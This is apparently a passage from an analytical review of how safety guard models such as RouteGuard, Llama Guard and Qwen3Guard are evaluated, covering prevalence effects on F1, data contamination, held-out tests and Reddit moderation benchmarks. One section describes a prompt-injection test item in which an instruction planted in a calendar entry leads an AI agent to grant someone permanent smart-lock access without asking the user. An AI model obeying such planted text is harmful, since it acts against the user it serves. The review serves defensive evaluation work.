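The guard's two rates are the same in every row, yet its F1 is 19 points higher at 33% than at 7%. In general, for a share of unsafe messages *p*, a recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *a*:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p*(1 + *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Even on ToxicChat, F1 depends on which messages the evaluator includes. Lin and colleagues computed it only on messages that people had labelled, about 13% of which are toxic, based on the counts in their summary of the dataset. A guard with the same two rates on those messages would have an F1 of about 75 instead of 65.

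Prevalence can also change which system looks better. In the earlier hypothetical example of how a team's errors multiply, the team had a recall of 85.5% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, and the single guard had 88% and 6%. At a prevalence of 7%, the team has an F1 of 71.7 and the single guard has 65.7. At 33%, the team's lead is only 0.4 points, and at 50% the single guard is ahead by 90.7 to 90.2. A team whose main strength is fewer false alarms will therefore compare better with a single guard on ToxicChat than on the OpenAI dataset, even if it handles both datasets equally well. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting recall and the false-alarm rate alongside F1.

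### Guards that have already seen the data

ToxicChat's test half is not unfamiliar data for a guard trained on the official training half, because both halves contain messages from the same chatbot in the same two weeks, labelled by the same people. A guard that never used ToxicChat could also be familiar with its source, the Vicuna demonstration, if it trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a much larger public collection that includes conversations from that demonstration.

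Published records don't establish which current guards have done this. Mozilla.ai documents a range of guards and puts a warning sign beside scores on datasets it lists as contaminated. Its page *Nemotron Content Safety*, about an NVIDIA guard, has this sign beside Aegis but not OpenAI Moderation, and doesn't list ToxicChat. The missing sign is only weak evidence that the guard never trained on OpenAI's samples, since developers don't always disclose all their training data.

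Official training and test splits can overlap too. Alderete and colleagues found that 219 of the 1,964 test examples in Aegis 2.0 had the same prompt as a training example. For 34 of these, the two copies had different labels, so a guard that memorised the training label would get the test example wrong.

Recent scores on the OpenAI dataset barely distinguish between guards, even ones that behave very differently on other data. Mozilla.ai's tests gave an F1 of 82.4 for the NVIDIA guard, 81.6 for WildGuard in *Wild Guard*, and 81.7 for PolyGuard, a model separate from the Poly-Guard benchmark. The whole range amounts to about ten of the 1,680 samples. But on harmless prompts from XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, the NVIDIA guard wrongly flagged 26% and PolyGuard 1.6%.

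Guard models' scores on ToxicChat still vary, but a guard's settings can affect its score as much as the choice of guard. Qwen3Guard's F1 differed by 14 points between its strict and loose modes. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, still uses ToxicChat to test guards.

### Leaving out a whole dataset

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much ordinary tests overstate performance on data from new sources. It covers jailbreaks, harmful requests and prompt injections (instructions hidden in emails, documents or other data that an AI agent reads). Its 18 datasets contain about 105,000 inputs, 47% of them malicious, but do not include ToxicChat or the OpenAI Moderation dataset.

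Fomin's classifiers were linear probes, which predict whether a text is malicious from a weighted sum of the numbers inside a language model as it reads the text. In ordinary cross-validation, Fomin mixed the datasets, divided the mixture into five parts, and tested on each part in turn with a probe trained on the other four, so every test input came from a dataset that the probe had also trained on. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on that one, and repeated this for each dataset. Two closely related datasets counted as one, which left 17 rounds.

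The results are given as area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. For probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out, so the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes, whose scales can differ, but accuracy on individual datasets also fell, by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points across six datasets with official test sets.

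One possible cause is that the probes learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so a probe that recognises one of these datasets can label its inputs correctly. A separate classifier identified the source dataset with 96.6% accuracy.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin broke the Llama model's internal activity into features that ideally each stand for one concept, and trained a probe on them. The next step was to compare each feature's weight in the full probe with its weight when one dataset was missing:

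retention = lowest value, over all datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with every dataset)

A feature with retention near 1 is useful whichever datasets are in the training data. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts, and 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) met that definition. The share would be 14% with a threshold of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

However, removing the 14 shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. Other features may carry the same information. The gap does not depend on single-label datasets either, since it was 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both malicious and harmless inputs. Seven standard methods for reducing dependence on the source changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap.

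Fine-tuned guards may have smaller or larger gaps than linear probes, but the same problem could affect a router. If a developer takes most cybersecurity examples from one dataset and most harassment examples from another, the router can learn to recognise the datasets' formats. It would then do well in ordinary tests but send a cyberattack request written in a new style to the wrong specialist. Testing the router on whole datasets left out of its training would reveal this.

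Leaving out one dataset mainly tests how a model handles a new source, because other datasets with the same kind of attack usually remain in training. To test a new kind of attack, the developer would have to leave out every dataset that contains it. Fomin's tests of finished guards give some idea of how much detection can drop. Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests but only 27.4% of indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in outside data. PromptGuard 2, Meta's detector for prompt attacks, caught only 36.7% of harmful requests but every attempt to extract hidden information, of which Llama Guard caught 15.2%. A team that used both would cover more kinds of attack than either alone if it called the right one for each input.

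*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three recent guards on 13 similar datasets. Average accuracy was 58% for Granite Guardian, 68% for Qwen3Guard and 69% for gpt-oss-safeguard, and the guards missed 46% to 59% of unsafe inputs on average. Several of the datasets contain prompt injections, which a content policy may not forbid, so these figures partly reflect what the guards were built to detect.

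Small guards trained on a single dataset may be especially vulnerable to such changes. Alderete and colleagues' classifiers, with 400 million parameters each, beat a prompted 8-billion-parameter model on Aegis 2.0 but did worse on two of three outside datasets. They also flagged 27% to 66% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, while the larger model flagged 2% to 3%. These results are a reason for caution about teams of small specialists. However, the prompted model was 20 times as large, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of specialised training.

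### Public prompts and new ones

Another way to avoid contamination is to write new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared nine guards on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. All nine were less accurate on the new prompts. Accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points for Granite Guardian 3.2, 26.2 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 45.6 for WildGuard and 57.2 for Qwen3Guard, which had been the most accurate on the public prompts.

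Part of each gap arises because about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that was right on 40% of harmful prompts and 95% of harmless ones in both sets would score 17 points lower on the new set. The difference in mix could explain much of the loss for guards that let most harmful prompts through, but only about 3 of the 57 points Qwen3Guard lost, because its accuracy was more similar on harmful and harmless prompts.

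Contamination might explain some of the rest, but Young says the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also harder, since many put a harmful request in a plausible business or research setting. In one, someone claiming to work for a supplier asks a company how to access its vendor database. Young counts this as social engineering, but a real supplier could ask the same question, and a guard that allows it may simply be following a more permissive policy.

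## A controlled comparison: RouteGuard against single guards

Most comparisons between guards involve several differences at once, because developers use different training data, model sizes and policies. In May 2026, Mo and colleagues published an experiment that removes some of these differences. They trained RouteGuard and several single guards on the same labelled conversations. They then tested all of them on other conversations from the same sources and, in a separate experiment, on two datasets kept out of training.

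### The GuardZoo data

The conversations come from GuardZoo, a collection that Mo and colleagues assembled from nine existing safety datasets. It contains 32,460 items, 16,037 safe and 16,423 unsafe. The nine datasets had used different categories, so the researchers relabelled the items under a single taxonomy of 15. Three language models voted on the labels, and human annotators then adjudicated. A data company supplied a core team of 20 to 30 annotators, who had to pass an exam before starting. The researchers reviewed the first 200 conversations themselves and later had random samples of the new labels inspected every day.

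About 35% of the unsafe items belong to more than one category. The other 10,647 are spread unevenly, with 2,259 in hate speech, discrimination or harassment, 640 in cyberattacks and 70 in child abuse. Macro category F1 gives child abuse the same weight as hate speech, while micro category F1 mostly reflects the common categories.

### One item's path through RouteGuard

In one GuardZoo item, a user asks an AI agent to fetch the details of a doctor's appointment from an online calendar. Someone has planted an instruction in the calendar entry for the agent to give another person permanent access to a smart lock, and the agent begins to do so. The item has three labels, agent safety, cyberattack and non-violent unethical behaviour, because the agent obeys text from an untrusted source, opens the lock to someone else and never asks the user.

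RouteGuard's router reads the whole item first. It is a Qwen3Guard model that Mo and colleagues fine-tuned to write out a set of domain names, and they built three versions of it, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. To make its training examples, they replaced each item's category labels with the domains that those categories belong to:

| Specialist | Categories it can name |
|---|---|
| Agent safety | Agent safety |
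| Cybersecurity | Cyberattacks; copyright violations; sensitive information about organisations and governments |
| Physical harm | Physical harm, weapons and drugs; self-harm; mental health crises; animal abuse; child abuse |
| Non-violent misconduct | Non-violent unethical behaviour |
| Social risks | Hate speech, discrimination and harassment; controversial topics and politics; misinformation; sexually explicit content |

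The table has only 14 categories. Mo and colleagues' list of specialists leaves out terrorism and organised crime. That may be an error in the list, but if no specialist covers this category, RouteGuard can never output it.

For the smart-lock item, the router should output the agent, cybersecurity and non-violent domains, and only those three specialists then run. Each specialist was trained to return all of an item's labels from its own domain, and an empty set for items outside it. The cybersecurity specialist should therefore return "cyberattack" here and nothing about unethical behaviour. The union of the three outputs gives all three labels.

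Two of the specialists, for agent safety and non-violent misconduct, have only one category each. Routing an input to either of them in effect selects the category, which the specialist can only confirm or reject. The other three specialists also have to choose among several labels.

### A very small lead on familiar sources

On test items from the sources used in training, RouteGuard's best micro category F1 was 72.21, with the 8-billion-parameter router. It scored 71.88 with the 4-billion-parameter router, and the best fine-tuned single guard scored 71.84. Retraining every system with a different random seed could easily reverse gaps this small.

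RouteGuard with the 0.6-billion-parameter router was worse than the best single guards at separating safe items from unsafe ones. Mo and colleagues call single guards a strong baseline for this task and say that RouteGuard's main advantage is in naming categories. We would expect this pattern if interference between harms is what limits single guards. But on familiar data, RouteGuard had almost no advantage in naming categories either.

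Guards that the researchers did not fine-tune scored much lower on categories. This is weak evidence about their quality, because they had never been trained on GuardZoo's taxonomy.

### Two readings of the out-of-domain results

For the out-of-domain test, Mo and colleagues removed every ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation item from the training data and tested on those items. They used GuardZoo's labels instead of the original ones, so the fine-tuned systems were tested on new sources under the same policy they were trained on. The test therefore cannot show how well any system would perform under a new policy.

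| System | Accuracy | Unsafe F1 | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B, fine-tuned | 83.13 | 46.43 | 20.55 | 34.59 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, fine-tuned | 81.45 | 36.94 | 19.23 | 23.08 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, fine-tuned | 84.77 | 66.11 | 28.93 | 46.38 |
| ShieldGemma 9B, fine-tuned | 83.88 | 65.64 | 24.52 | 44.25 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 86.76 | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |
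| RouteGuard, 8B router | 87.09 | 66.33 | 30.37 | 53.00 |

RouteGuard roughly matches Llama Guard 3 on unsafe F1, scoring 0.2 points higher with its larger router and slightly lower with its smaller one. It is better at identifying the kind of harm, with a micro category F1 of 53.08 against 46.38, and has higher accuracy.

RouteGuard's unsafe F1 is about 20 points higher than that of the single 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model and about 29 points higher than that of the 8-billion-parameter one.

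For an operator choosing a system, the comparison with Llama Guard 3 matters most, because it was the best single guard in the test. The comparison with Qwen3Guard would normally be the better test of whether dividing the work helps, because RouteGuard's router and specialists started from the same family of models. However, that comparison is informative only if the single Qwen3Guards performed about as well as such guards can after this training, and there are reasons to doubt that they did.

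Every system named categories less accurately on the held-out datasets than on familiar sources. With the 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard's micro category F1 fell from 71.88 to 53.08 and its macro category F1 from 70.24 to 31.01. The macro figure may exaggerate the loss, because Mo and colleagues' formula averages over all 15 categories, including some that neither held-out dataset was built to cover, such as failures of AI agents. Standard software often scores a category with no examples as zero. If five categories were absent and scored this way, a perfect guard would get 66.7. It is safer to compare the systems' macro scores with each other than with their scores on familiar data.

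### The errors behind nearly equal F1 scores

Accuracy and unsafe F1 together reveal how many unsafe items each system caught. Accuracy gives the total number of errors, and rearranging the formula for F1 then gives:

correct flags = F1 × errors / (2 × (1 − F1))

Llama Guard 3 made 152.3 errors per 1,000 items, so it correctly flagged about 149 per 1,000 (0.6611 × 152.3 / (2 × 0.3389)). RouteGuard with the larger router correctly flagged 127.

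These counts also imply that between 154 and about 240 of every 1,000 test items are unsafe. ShieldGemma caught 154, and if there were more than about 240, the single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard would need a negative number of false alarms to reach its published accuracy. The next table assumes 200. A different number would change the last two columns by the same amount in every row, so it wouldn't affect the differences between systems.

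| System, per 1,000 items | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 73 | 127 | 42 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 54 | 146 | 40 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 149 | 51 | 101 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 154 | 46 | 115 |
| RouteGuard, 4B router | 129 | 71 | 61 |
| RouteGuard, 8B router | 127 | 73 | 56 |

Llama Guard 3 and RouteGuard have nearly the same F1, but per 1,000 items, RouteGuard misses about 20 more unsafe ones and raises about 45 fewer false alarms. An operator might prefer RouteGuard if the main worry is annoying ordinary users, or Llama Guard 3 if it is missing threats.

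Part of this difference could come from the cut-off alone. Mo and colleagues could have tested this by raising the cut-off of the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 until it produced as few false alarms as RouteGuard, then comparing how many unsafe items each caught. Without this test, it is unclear which system separates safe from unsafe items better.

The accuracy scores are not very informative here. Only 200 of every 1,000 items are unsafe, so a guard that flagged nothing would score 80%, only slightly below the 81.45% of the single 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

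RouteGuard's 6.7-point lead in naming categories is more convincing, because it comes despite more missed unsafe items. The category scores cover only unsafe items, and a missed item counts against every label it should have had, so RouteGuard must be labelling the items it catches more accurately. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 items are unsafe, each has exactly one correct label, and a guard gives one label to each item it flags. RouteGuard would then choose the right category for about 68% of the unsafe items it catches, and Llama Guard 3 for about 54%. These percentages are rough because many real items have several labels.

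### Why did the single Qwen3Guards miss so much?

RouteGuard can flag an item only if its router calls a specialist. Its 4-billion-parameter router therefore sent at least 129 unsafe items per 1,000 to some specialist, while the single guard that started from the same 4-billion-parameter model caught 73. The specialists cannot explain this gap, because they can only confirm or reject items the router has already singled out. The router, itself a single model covering every kind of harm, was much better than the single guard at detecting unsafe items.

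The main known difference between the two models is that the router learned to choose among five domains and the single guard among 15 categories. Suppose a model gives a 40% probability to "safe" and 20% each to harassment, misinformation and sexual content. It would write "safe" if it had to choose the most likely category, but if it had to choose the most likely domain, it would call the social specialist, because the three social categories total 60%. An effect like this could make a router more sensitive without any benefit from specialists. Mo and colleagues could test this by training a single guard to name five domains, or by scoring the router alone as a safe-or-unsafe guard.

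The number of categories is probably not the whole explanation, though, because Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma also learned GuardZoo's 15 categories and caught two to three times as many unsafe items as the single Qwen3Guards.

The Qwen3Guard models were not weak on these datasets before fine-tuning, either. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives F1 scores on the original labels for the guards as released. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), which introduces a small guard for Russian and English, reports new ToxicChat results for some of the same models. The table shows both sets of results beside Mo and colleagues' scores after fine-tuning. The Qwen Team's figures for its own models are for loose mode.

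| Guard | ToxicChat, as released (Qwen Team) | OpenAI Moderation, as released (Qwen Team) | ToxicChat, as released (Oblakov and colleagues) | Both, relabelled, after GuardZoo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 82.8 | 80.7 | 58 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 81.3 | 58 | 36.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 30 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | not reported | 65.6 |

The two sets of ToxicChat scores for the released models differ widely, and Oblakov and colleagues warn that an unexpectedly low score may reflect the software they used to run each guard. In both sets, Qwen3Guard 8B still leads Llama Guard 3 by about 28 or 29 points. On OpenAI Moderation, it led by about two points in loose mode but trailed by almost 11 in strict mode. After training on GuardZoo, it trailed Llama Guard 3 by 29 points on the two datasets combined.

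The last column uses different labels, so the table cannot show exactly how much any guard's performance changed. But the relabelling applied equally to every guard, and it alone probably didn't reverse such a large difference. More likely, GuardZoo training damaged the single Qwen3Guards' ability to handle unfamiliar messages. The Qwen Team trained these models on 1.19 million examples, and training on a much smaller set of new examples can overwrite some of what a model has learned. Yet the same family of models worked well as RouteGuard's router after training on the same sources, so any damage depended on how Mo and colleagues trained the models or on the output they asked for.

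Another warning sign is that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored 9.5 points lower on unsafe F1 than the 4-billion-parameter one, even though the released versions of the two had scored almost the same. A result that varies this much with model size, and in the unexpected direction, may also vary a lot between training runs.

The mix of safe and unsafe training examples probably doesn't explain why the single guards flagged too little. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples made its guards pass some borderline messages they had previously flagged. But GuardZoo is about half unsafe overall, and the held-out items are at most 24% unsafe, so more than half of the items left for training must be unsafe. That mix should have pushed the single guards towards flagging too much.

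The same finding may help explain why RouteGuard raised few false alarms. Each specialist was trained to return an empty set for safe items and for harms in other domains. If these examples outnumbered the harmful ones from its own domain, training would have made the specialist less likely to confirm harms the router had flagged. Training a single guard on a larger share of safe examples could have some of the same effect.

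### Had some of the guards already seen the test data?

A guard could do well on ToxicChat or OpenAI Moderation because its original developer had trained on them, even if Mo and colleagues had not. The Qwen Team used human-annotated and synthetic examples but does not name the human-annotated sources. For Llama Guard 3's English data, Meta started with prompts from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset, and added further human and synthetic data, according to the model's download page, *Llama Guard 3 8B*. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, lists ShieldGemma's data sources as hh-rlhf and in-house data. None of these descriptions names either test set, but they are too vague to rule out training on them.

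Earlier exposure to the test data cannot easily explain why RouteGuard beat the single Qwen3Guards. Both started from the same models, so exposure should have helped them equally, unless fine-tuning erased more of its effect from one than from the other. Exposure could matter more in the comparison with Llama Guard 3, because RouteGuard would have had an unfair advantage if the Qwen Team had trained on the test data and Meta had not.

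GuardZoo itself may contain some related conversations. Another of its sources is WildGuardMix, a collection of training and test data for guards. *WildGuard* (2024) describes the training part as 86,759 items, some of them from real conversations between users and chatbots, and a few could come from the same public demonstration as ToxicChat's messages. Any benefit from this would go to all the fine-tuned systems, though not necessarily equally.

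Oblakov and colleagues, who also used WildGuardMix, checked their guard's training data for such overlap with its tests. They found 3.2% of ToxicChat and 0.42% of OpenAI Moderation in the training data. Removing the overlapping items changed the guard's F1 by at most 1.7 points on ToxicChat and by less than 0.5 points on OpenAI Moderation. Their search compared word sequences, so it would have missed translated or heavily disguised copies. Overlap on this scale is too small to account for a 20-point lead, but it could decide a near tie like the one between RouteGuard and Llama Guard 3.

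### Other routers with the same specialists

Mo and colleagues replaced RouteGuard's router with each of four simpler routers and kept the same five specialists. The k-nearest-neighbour router finds the training conversations most similar to a new one and copies their domains. The MLP router is a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of the conversation. RouterDC learns to place each conversation close to the domains it belongs to. GraphRouter treats conversations and domains as points in a network and predicts the links between them. All four label each domain as needed or not, with one extra label for the null route.

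| Router, out of domain | Unsafe F1 | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest-neighbour | 29.47 | 16.97 | 19.34 |
| MLP | 50.99 | 26.23 | 37.79 |
| RouterDC | 51.12 | 23.26 | 37.81 |
| GraphRouter | 54.09 | 23.84 | 38.78 |
| RouteGuard, 4B | 66.05 | 31.01 | 53.08 |

With the same specialists, unsafe F1 ranged from 29 to 66 depending on the router. By the error calculation used above, GraphRouter's team caught about 95 unsafe items per 1,000, while RouteGuard with the 8-billion-parameter router caught 127. The two teams raised almost exactly the same number of false alarms, so a different cut-off cannot explain the gap.

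The k-nearest-neighbour router did worst, as one might expect when new messages do not resemble any in the training data. Its team caught only 43 unsafe items per 1,000, fewer than any single guard. Three of the four simpler routers did better than the single Qwen3Guards, which supports the idea that those guards were unusually weak after fine-tuning.

RouteGuard's router has three advantages over the simpler ones: it is a large language model, it writes its answer as text, and the Qwen Team had already trained it to moderate. The experiment doesn't separate their effects, but the prior training in moderation could well be the most important. If so, a good routed team needs a good generalist guard as its router.

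### Five guards trained on everything

To test whether the specialists' separate domains matter, Mo and colleagues built another team from five 0.6-billion-parameter guards, each trained on all 15 categories. These guards differed only in their random seeds. A router chose a fixed number of them for each item. To create the router's training examples, the researchers tried every combination of that size (ten pairs, for teams of two) and recorded which came closest to the correct labels.

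With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, the best pair of all-category guards slightly beat RouteGuard on macro category F1. With a 4-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard scored higher, with a macro F1 of 70.24 and a micro F1 of 71.88, while the all-category pair hardly improved. Mo and colleagues conclude that a system makes better use of a larger router when its guards are specialists.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the all-category team had an almost impossible routing problem. Its five guards differed only by chance, so little in an item's text indicated which two would label it correctly. RouteGuard's router only has to recognise the subject. The result therefore shows that routing to specialists is easier, but not that a specialist judges an item the router has flagged better than a generalist would.

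A better control would keep RouteGuard's router and send everything it flags to one all-category guard of 0.6 billion parameters. If this system matched RouteGuard, the specialists would be unnecessary. The published scores from the all-category experiment also cover only familiar sources, so they cannot explain RouteGuard's results on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation.

### Which harms benefit from a specialist

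Mo and colleagues also compared specialists with single guards in each domain, using macro F1 over that domain's categories. The test data come from familiar sources, and the router's mistakes don't affect the specialists' scores.

| Domain | 0.6B specialist | 8B specialist | 0.6B single guard | 8B single guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent safety | 94.4 | 93.6 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.7 | 83.7 | 80.6 | 81.4 |
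| Physical harm | 78.6 | 80.3 | 73.1 | 78.3 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.5 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Social risks | 70.7 | 71.8 | 68.9 | 74.2 |
| Average | 81.8 | 82.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 |

The small specialists beat a single guard of the same size in four of the five domains, and by 4.6 points on average across all five. They also beat the 8-billion-parameter single guard by 1.8 points on average. But much of this advantage comes from agent safety, where they led the same-sized guard by nearly 14 points. Without that domain, their average lead over the same-sized guard falls to 2.3 points, and the 8-billion-parameter guard leads them by 0.6 points.

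Unlike the other domains, agent safety consists of logs of an AI agent's actions, and Qwen3Guard's original policy has no category for an agent that misuses its tools. This may favour a specialist, which only had to detect this one kind of harm, while the single guard had to add it to the categories it already covered. An operator adding another unfamiliar type of threat might see a similar gain from a specialist, but the evidence comes from a single domain.

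On social risks, by contrast, the 8-billion-parameter single guard beat the small specialist by 3.6 points and the specialist of its own size by 2.4. A lack of capacity therefore cannot fully explain why the small specialist did worse. The social domain combines hate speech, politics, misinformation and sexual content, which may interfere with one another as much as any other harms do. Examples from outside the domain may also help the single guard, for instance by showing how a threat of violence differs from an insult. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the categories differently might work better.

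This weakness matters for the out-of-domain test because hate, harassment and sexual content make up much of the OpenAI Moderation taxonomy, and offensive language is central to ToxicChat's definition of toxicity. RouteGuard named harms better than Llama Guard 3 on data where its social specialist probably handled many of the examples. That specialist was not especially strong on familiar data, so some of the advantage may again have come from the router, which had already narrowed the choice to one or two domains.

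Increasing the specialists' size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised their average score by only 0.8 points, and scores for agent safety and cybersecurity did not improve. Operators can therefore keep the specialists small and devote their computing resources to the router. The released Qwen3Guard models followed a similar pattern, with the smallest scoring only about five points below the largest on ToxicChat and four on OpenAI Moderation in loose mode.

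### Missing tests and replications

RouteGuard with the 0.6-billion-parameter router has no published out-of-domain scores. This version would most interest operators with little computing power, and it was the weakest on familiar data. Mo and colleagues ran the out-of-domain test only on single guards that had done well on familiar sources, so the smaller single guards have no scores either.

This test also omits the released guards. In loose mode, Qwen3Guard 8B had an F1 above 80 on both datasets with their original labels, while no system in the out-of-domain test exceeded 67 with GuardZoo's labels. These numbers are not directly comparable, but an operator who needs only a safe-or-unsafe decision might do better with a released guard than with anything fine-tuned on GuardZoo, including RouteGuard. Running the released guards on the relabelled items would show whether this is true and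 would take little work.

Mo and colleagues combine ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation into one score, which would not show if a system did well on chatbot messages and badly on passages from web pages, or the reverse. The score also depends on how many items come from each dataset, because the two differ so much in prevalence.

Each system in the out-of-domain table has a single score, with no repeated training runs or error bars. RouteGuard's 6.7-point advantage over Llama Guard 3 in micro category F1 may well be real, particularly as both large versions of RouteGuard have it. Differences of a few tenths of a point in unsafe F1 can't be interpreted without an estimate of the variation between runs. For the single Qwen3Guards, even a difference of several points is hard to interpret.

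Mo and colleagues note that their out-of-domain test covers new sources but not new languages, new media such as images, or rapidly emerging threats. They separately tested adding new domains.

No other research group appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. The most informative replication would use Llama Guard 3 for both the router and the specialists, and compare that team with the single fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 over several training runs. This would show whether dividing the work still helps when the single guard performs well on unfamiliar data.

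## Tests on the decisions of real platforms and communities

Mo and colleagues relabelled their test data under a single taxonomy, so every fine-tuned system was tested on the policy it had learned. Policies on real platforms are less uniform. On Reddit, volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, under its own rules, and the right answer for a comment is whatever that subreddit's moderators decided. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a satirical insult about someone's appearance, which most subreddits forbid and r/RoastMe encourages. A guard that doesn't know where the insult appeared will misjudge it either on r/RoastMe or on the subreddits that forbid it.

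Knowing a community's written rules may not be enough to predict what it removes. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trained a separate classifier on each subreddit's past removals and found that communities with the same norm, such as "Be civil", apply different criteria for removing comments.

### Moderators' decisions as labels

Kachwala and colleagues collected 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 subreddits, using public comments in which moderators had explained what a user did wrong. They paired each violation with a comment from the same discussion that moderators had left alone. Given the subreddit's rules, a model must choose the broken rule or "no rules broken", so always choosing the latter scores 50%. GPT-5.2 scored at most 57.7%, even with the discussion and the original post as context. Its accuracy was 69% on civility rules and 63% on self-promotion, but only 44% on relevance and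 43% on low-effort comments. General-purpose models seem to apply widely shared norms much more accurately than local ones.

Moderators also disagree with each other. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million actions from 24 subreddits that publish their moderation logs, most of them political or controversial. 13.5% of the actions were in cases where at least two moderators made opposite decisions. Many of these disputes began with a crude keyword filter. One filter for racism removed a harmless comment because it contained the word "europoor".

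Alipour and colleagues then asked language models to predict the final decision. Llama 70B's F1, averaged over approvals and removals, was 61 in cases where human moderators had not disagreed and 51, about the same as guessing, in cases where they had disagreed.

Wrong labels lower every system's score and make differences between systems harder to detect. If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a perfect model scores 90% accuracy, and the gap between any two models shrinks by a fifth.

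### MoMoE's two teams

*MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of specialist models on communities that none of them had trained on. The name stands for "Mixture of Moderation Experts", but the experts are separate models, not parts of one network. The training data come from a public collection of comments that Reddit moderators removed between May 2016 and February 2017, along with comments they kept.

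One team has seven community experts. The researchers trained five on subreddits about politics, science, history, anime and video games, and the other two on the discussion forums r/changemyview and r/AskReddit. They took 10,000 comments from each subreddit and set aside a fifth for testing. The other team has five norm experts, which cover civility, bad-faith or unsupported arguments, low-effort or off-topic comments, spam and misinformation, and rules about the structure of discussions. This team is closer to RouteGuard because it divides the work by type of violation. The researchers used GPT-4o to label each removed comment with the rule it had probably broken, and the label was correct in 87% of the 140 cases they checked.

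Goyal and colleagues built both teams twice, once from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and once from Mistral NeMo. They also tried two ways of weighting the experts:

- A small classifier estimates which subreddit or type of violation a comment belongs to, and its probabilities become the weights. On familiar data, it identified the subreddit 78% of the time and the type of violation 62% of the time.
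- A similarity method compares the comment with all the comments from each subreddit or type of violation, and gives more weight to experts whose comments are more similar.

The system then selects the experts with the highest weights, from one expert up to the whole team, and combines their decisions by majority vote or weighted sum. A majority vote counts each selected expert equally. For a weighted sum, the system adds the weights of the experts that voted for removal and removes the comment if the total exceeds 0.5.

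Under the weighted sum, an expert with a weight above 0.5 determines the result alone, which amounts to routing the comment to a single specialist. For example, if the seven weights are 0.55, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02, and only the first expert votes to remove the comment, the weighted sum is 0.55 and the comment is removed, whereas a majority vote would keep it by six to one. With the classifier's weights, a single expert determined the result for about 73% of the community team's test comments. The similarity weights were much more even, and 87% of decisions needed at least three experts.

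### Results on 30 unfamiliar subreddits

The test used 30 other subreddits, including r/food, r/nba, r/personalfinance and r/depression. The system had no information about which subreddit a comment came from. Goyal and colleagues compared the teams with single models they had fine-tuned on the pooled training data, and with prompted and off-the-shelf models.

| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Community experts, best version | 72 |
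| Norm experts, best version | 67 |
| Single Mistral model, pooled data | 65.6 |
| Single Llama model, pooled data | 63.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 52.1 |
| Detoxify, a toxicity classifier | 38 |

With Mistral models and the weighted sum, the community experts' F1 ranged from 52 on r/hillaryclinton to 81 on r/Overwatch, a video game subreddit. The norm experts' scores stayed between 66 and 72. Goyal and colleagues conclude that community experts do best when the new community resembles a familiar one, while norm experts are more consistent.

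On the seven familiar subreddits, both Mistral teams did slightly worse on average than each subreddit's own expert, by 2.4 points for the community team and 4.4 for the norm team. The community team's largest loss was on r/changemyview, where F1 fell from 91.8 to 86.7, while on r/politics it gained 0.2. When a subreddit has its own expert, that expert alone is therefore usually a better choice than a team. Goyal and colleagues did not report how the single pooled models performed on these seven subreddits, so it is unclear whether an expert beats a generalist on its own subreddit.

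### More voting than routing

A majority vote of Mistral community experts produced the score of 72 with both weighting methods. Community teams generally did better with more experts. When all seven experts vote, each has one vote regardless of its weight, so the router has no effect and the result is evidence for voting.

The weighted sum shows what happened when the system relied more on routing. The table compares the average F1 of the community experts and the single models over the 30 subreddits.

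| System | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights (one expert usually decides) | 67 | 62 |
| Similarity weights (several experts usually decide) | 71 | 67 |
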